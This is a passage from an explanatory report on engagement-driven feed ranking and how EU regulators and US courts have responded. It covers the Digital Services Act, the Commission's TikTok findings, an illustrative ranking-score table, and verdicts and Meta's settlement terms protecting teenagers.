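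Their own proposal is that a system should respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. This is hard to disagree with, mainly because "relevant" leaves open which reasons and which people count, so the dispute remains unresolved.

Users have the best claim to decide about harms to themselves. If Nightjar asked them and most wanted the gentler ranking, the managers would have little argument for keeping the current one. But users can't consent on behalf of others, so the readers who enjoy posts against cyclists have no authority over what happens to cyclists. Harms of that kind seem to call for a public decision. However, a government that decides what a feed is for also influences what millions of people read, and many people would trust it with that power even less than they trust the company.

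A public body can avoid some of this danger by setting limits on what companies do without choosing their goals. For example, it could forbid an operator from knowingly continuing to harm its users' sleep without a good reason, and nobody would have to define a good video. Within such limits, a company could choose its own goal, as a newspaper does, provided it states the goal precisely enough for others to notice when the company fails to meet it. By that standard, Facebook needed to explain why the ranking it had introduced to improve well-being made no measurable difference to well-being.

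## What have regulators and courts been able to enforce?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets companies choose what their feeds are for, but requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the harm their feeds may cause. The United States has no comparable federal law, so state attorneys general and injured users have sued under older rules on negligence and consumer protection. By early December 2026, the American cases had produced billions of dollars and binding limits on how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had gone further in one respect by challenging TikTok's use of viewing time to rank videos, but that case was unfinished.

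### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Article 34 requires these platforms to assess each year the systemic risks that arise from their design or use, including foreseeable damage to physical and mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the ranking system contributes to those risks. Article 35 requires the company to reduce them through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include changing the ranking system.

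Under Article 34, a company that fails to look for harm is in breach. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a feed injured any particular person, because foreseeable effects count as well as actual ones. A platform of TikTok's size in Nightjar's position would have to assess its users' lost sleep and act on it.

Four other articles deal with information and choice:

- Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their ranking systems in their terms and conditions, with the reasons for each one's relative importance.
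- Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year.
- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling the user.
- Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works, and gives approved outside researchers access to data for studying systemic risks.

None of these four requirements controls what a feed optimises. Article 27 requires an explanation in words, so a company can probably comply without publishing its signal weights, though X published some voluntarily in August. A platform can satisfy Article 38 with a list of the most-watched videos in the user's country, which uses no personal profile but still ranks by engagement. The audits and data access are more useful because they can supply evidence for a case under Articles 34 and 35.

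Article 28 adds a general duty to protect minors, which also applies to smaller platforms. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this duty rules out endless scrolling and autoplay videos for minors, as Verfassungsblog explains.

### The TikTok findings

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. It has since issued several sets of preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company can answer before the Commission makes a decision.

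The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 February 2026 concerned TikTok's addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode". The Commission also found that TikTok's tools for managing screen time were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its ranking system, though it did not specify how.

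It also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. In the two-selves model, frequent visits would suggest that users value the app, but the Commission thinks they may be compulsive. Each could be true of some people, and TikTok could find out by asking a sample of frequent visitors whether they had wanted to open the app.

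The findings of 6 November were about "rabbit holes". In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission says that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok shows, which can do harm if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The harm may come from repetition, even if no single video breaks TikTok's rules.

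This time the Commission objected to the ranking algorithm's use of viewing time as a proxy. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, reports the Commission's view that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

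TikTok rejected both sets of findings. In February it called them "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November it called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on either set by early December 2026. If it confirms its views, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

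### How TikTok assessed its own risk

TikTok accepted in its 2025 risk assessment that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that watching many similar videos may affect well-being even if each video is permitted. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined how the company still reached a reassuring conclusion.

TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category, "online engagement risks", which includes rabbit holes, dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell from these ratings how likely TikTok thought a rabbit hole was, or whether it was more likely for a 14-year-old than for an adult.

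TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion models" that avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row. The assessment doesn't specify how much repetition is too much. As evidence for the medium rating, TikTok cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models deal with videos that TikTok permits, so the number of removals doesn't show whether they work. Isola also objects that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them rather than by their effect.

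These are also proxy failures, because the law requires effective safeguards and TikTok measured something easier. Isola proposes measuring how often, and for how long, users receive a run of recommendations that become harmful through repetition. TikTok could do this from its own logs, but someone would first have to define a harmful run.

### What happens without viewing time

TikTok does not publish its signal weights, so this illustration of the Commission's proposal uses an invented feed. A user keeps pressing "not interested" on dieting videos but can't help watching them. The next video can be either another one about dieting or one about cooking.

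| | Dieting video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time (seconds) | 40 | 15 |
| Probability of "not interested" | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Probability of watching to the end | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score: 1 point a second, −20 for "not interested" | 28 | 14.6 |
| Score: 1 point a second, −50 for "not interested" | 10 | 14 |
| Score: no viewing time, −20 for "not interested" | −12 | −0.4 |
| Score: 50 for watching to the end, −20 for "not interested" | 23 | 14.6 |

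With the original weights, the dieting video ranks first, although the user will probably reject it. The cooking video ranks first if the operator raises the penalty to 50 or removes viewing time, so both of the Commission's suggestions work here. But if the operator replaces viewing time with the probability of watching to the end, the dieting video ranks first again. A ban on one named signal is therefore easy to get round unless it also covers signals that closely track it.

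The Commission's description of the loop includes likes as well as viewing time, so a feed that ignored viewing time could still lead people who like sad videos to more of them. TikTok would also lose its most plentiful data, and a feed that learns only from the minority who press buttons may serve everyone else badly. Telling TikTok to keep harmful runs of videos below a stated frequency would leave it free to choose the signals and would be harder to evade. The Commission would then have to specify how many videos about sadness are too many.

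### Why American plaintiffs sue over design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If parents sue because a feed showed their daughter videos about dieting, the company can reply that other people made the videos. Plaintiffs therefore sue over what the company itself made or said, such as infinite scroll, notifications and assurances that the app is safe.

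Courts have increasingly let such claims proceed. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not bar a state's design claims against Meta. In August a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to stop a trial in the states' case, according to *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

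Ranking is hard to classify as either design or content. Infinite scroll is easy to describe as a design feature because it works the same way whatever the posts are about, but a ranking system selects particular posts, which is close to what a publisher does. A plaintiff who challenges how a platform weights its ranking signals probably takes a bigger legal risk than one who challenges autoplay, which may help explain why American remedies have concentrated on design features.

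### Los Angeles and New Mexico

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their products in ways that contributed to a girl's mental health problems. It awarded $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube's owner, Google, $1.8 million. Meta is appealing, according to a law scholar's analysis in DT Next (2026).

The sum is trivial for either company, but more than 3,000 similar lawsuits were pending against social media companies. If 3,000 of them each led to a $6 million award, the total would be $18 billion. This figure is only illustrative, because plaintiffs' injuries differ and other juries may disagree with this one.

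New Mexico sued Meta for endangering children and breaking the state's consumer protection law. On 24 March a jury found 75,000 violations of that law, the Unfair Practices Act, and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each violation. On 6 August a court ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million towards repairing the harm and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta is challenging both sums.

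Ninety hours a month averages about three hours a day, but a teenager could spend an entire weekend on Instagram and still comply with the order by using it less during the rest of the month.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children, misleading the public about the harm and collecting data from children under 13. Eight days later Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day as a consent judgment, which makes its terms enforceable as a court order. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

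News reports give the value as $16.7 billion, $17 billion or $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments in the agreement itself:

| Payment ($ billion) | Guaranteed | Conditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states | 11.66 | 5.02 | 16.68 |
| States' legal and investigation costs | 0.08 | – | 0.08 |
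| Separate claims over Facebook users' data | 0.46 | – | 0.46 |
| Whole agreement | 12.19 | 5.02 | 17.21 |

The lowest figure in the press covers only the instalments. Meta's own figure is $18 billion, and News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) says this reportedly includes a separate settlement with Texas, which was not part of this case. Nearly half a billion dollars settles remaining complaints from the Cambridge Analytica affair about sharing users' private information, and is unrelated to how a feed ranks posts.

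Even the full amount, about $1.7 billion a year, is small for Meta, which earned $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, Meta earns enough from advertising to cover a year's payment in less than three days.

### What changes for teenagers

The design terms matter more than the money. They apply by default to users under 18 in the participating states, and only a parent can relax the main limits.

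| Feature | New default or option |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, including multiple accounts |
| Night | No access to feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | Mostly muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours |
| Long sessions | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day |
| Likes | Numbers hidden |
| Appearance filters | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
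| Ranking | A chronological feed of followed accounts, for those who choose it |

Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 to make most of the other changes, so nobody yet knows how teenagers will respond.

The chronological feed is the only item in the table that lets a teenager avoid the engagement proxy. Meta must offer teenagers the choice every 90 days, unless they turn the reminders off, and can't preselect either answer. Users rarely look for such settings, so the prompts should lead more of them to try the feed than an option in a menu would. Those who decline will still get a feed ranked by engagement.

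A less noticed clause on rabbit holes requires Meta to keep interrupting repeated exposure to posts that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in large numbers, such as those about dieting, muscular bodies and emotional distress. Meta says it already does this on Instagram. The safeguard resembles TikTok's dispersion models, which the Commission considers ineffective.

The two-hour limit does not count time spent on messages or on videos of 22 minutes or more. A teenager who has used up two hours on short clips can go on to a 25-minute video. Meta is not allowed to suggest this when the limit is reached, but PPC Land argues that the exemption gives the company a reason to move teenagers towards longer videos. Counted minutes are a proxy for harmful use, and Meta could reduce them without reducing the total time teenagers spend on its apps.

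### Who checks, and for how long

Meta and a committee of attorneys general had until 26 October 2026 to choose an independent auditor. The auditor can demand access to internal documents, staff and raw data, and must publish a summary of each annual report. If a report identifies a serious gap, Meta must get the auditor's approval for a plan to fix it. This arrangement meets most of Bovens's definition of accountability, because Meta has to answer questions from a body that can judge its answers, and a court can enforce the terms.

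Most of the agreement's obligations last ten years, but the checking ends sooner, after five annual reports. The daily limit and the night-time block last only five years unless Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules. If they do, both measures will last ten years, the daily limit will fall to one hour per app, and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The states receive the conditional $5 billion only if those rivals accept the time limits and the most profitable of them also agree to pay. The judge questioned how likely this was, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*. She also worried about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts. The condition gives Meta a reason to want stricter rules for everybody, since its competitors would otherwise gain the time that users stop spending on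 its platforms. But Meta also keeps the $5 billion if the rivals refuse.

All the protections depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. Within a year, the age checks it licenses from other companies must mistake no more than 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds, and 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds, for adults. Up to 100 in every 1,000 17-year-olds could therefore lose every protection without anyone breaching the agreement. The looser targets for Meta's own methods would allow 140 in the first year. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta builds these systems and has a commercial interest in their results, although the agreement requires accredited outsiders to test them annually.

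Meta also announced an independent foundation to study social media with data from consenting users. Several reports list the foundation among the terms, but PPC Land found no mention of it in the signed agreement, so the states probably can't enforce it.

### What the internal documents proved

The states alleged that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and poor body image in teenagers while the company played down these risks in public. If the allegation is true, Meta's managers were in the same position as Nightjar's after the study.

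The parties settled before a jury could decide whether the states' evidence proved this. Jurors in Oakland had heard from two whistleblowers and a psychology expert, and Instagram's chief executive, Adam Mosseri, had only begun to testify. DT Next's analyst regrets that the public will now see only part of the evidence about Meta's research and how its lawyers handled the findings. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge had concerns about how Meta handled lawyer-client confidentiality. A settlement gets changes to the product sooner than a trial followed by years of appeals, but the public learns less about who knew what.

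The Los Angeles verdict does not fill the gap, because a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, which may mean only that it should have known of a danger. The leaked memo about Zuckerberg's reluctance to sacrifice Facebook's engagement score still reveals more about engagement targets than either verdict does, but it concerns the feed in general and not what Meta knew about teenagers.

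### The companies' defences

Causation is the hardest issue for the plaintiffs. A teenager who spends five hours a day on Instagram and becomes depressed may have been lonely already, and the loneliness may explain both the heavy use and the depression. The large experiments on feeds did not find that engagement ranking lowers adults' general well-being, and none was designed to study teenagers. Companies can therefore point to a real scientific dispute, even if a jury in Los Angeles was persuaded in one girl's case.

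How much this helps them depends on the type of claim. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to connect the design to her injury. Consumer protection law usually penalises the company's conduct, so New Mexico could collect $5,000 for each violation without proving what Instagram had done to each child. The DSA requires only that the company properly assess and reduce a foreseeable risk. A company that is unsure how large the harm is therefore has a reason to investigate further, and its uncertainty is a weak excuse for not having done so.

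American companies can also argue that arranging posts is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated feeds that apply a platform's own content standards as expression, but left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company therefore has a weaker claim to protection if it says its ranking simply gives people what they engage with. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge went further and ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech, according to PPC Land. Higher courts may not agree.

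Another common defence is that users already have tools to protect themselves, as TikTok argued in November when it referred to the control it gives users. This is a fair point if the tools work, since adults should be able to choose their own feeds. But a button gives users little control if the ranking formula outweighs it. A company can easily check this by comparing users' feeds before and after they press the button.

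The companies are also challenging new laws before regulators can use them. In early November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over a law that bars social media companies from giving users under 16 access to potentially addictive features, Engadget reports. The outcome may determine whether a state can require every company to do what Meta agreed to do in its deal with the attorneys general. If it can't, the attorneys general will have to pursue TikTok, Snap and YouTube one at a time.

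### Which remedies reach the proxy?

| Action | Effect on what the feed optimises | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | None; damages only | Meta is appealing |
| New Mexico judgments | None; money and a monthly limit | Meta is challenging them |
| Meta's settlement | Minors can opt out of personalised ranking | In force, with most changes due by February 2027 |
| EU findings on TikTok's addictive design | Unspecified changes to ranking | Preliminary |
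| EU findings on TikTok's rabbit holes | Less weight on viewing time, or none | Preliminary |

The Commission has finished cases on other subjects. In May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million after investigators found dangerous baby toys and faulty chargers widely available there, according to Press.lv's *Еврокомиссия*. On 30 November it made Meta's promises about reporting illegal content legally binding. Users will need two clicks to reach the reporting tool instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. It is much harder to establish that a feed relies too heavily on viewing time than to count clicks or test a charger. A separate investigation into addictive design at Facebook and Instagram is also still open.

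The Center for Digital Democracy argues that the American settlement changes the features of Meta's platforms but not the "engine", meaning the sale of young people's attention to advertisers. That is largely right about ranking, because within the two hours Meta can still choose the posts most likely to keep a teenager watching. But a limit on use has an advantage over a better proxy, because it can be set without agreement on what a good feed is. It also removes some of Meta's incentive to make the feed more absorbing, since a teenager who has reached the limit can't spend any more counted time on it that day.

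Damages could indirectly change the proxy a system optimises, if enough verdicts made some kinds of engagement cost a company more than they earn. The amounts are currently too small for that, and a company may find it cheaper to add warnings than to change its formula.

The American daily limit and night-time block also end when a user turns 18. The Commission's findings cover vulnerable adults as well as minors, so if it orders TikTok to stop ranking by viewing time, the change could protect people of any age.
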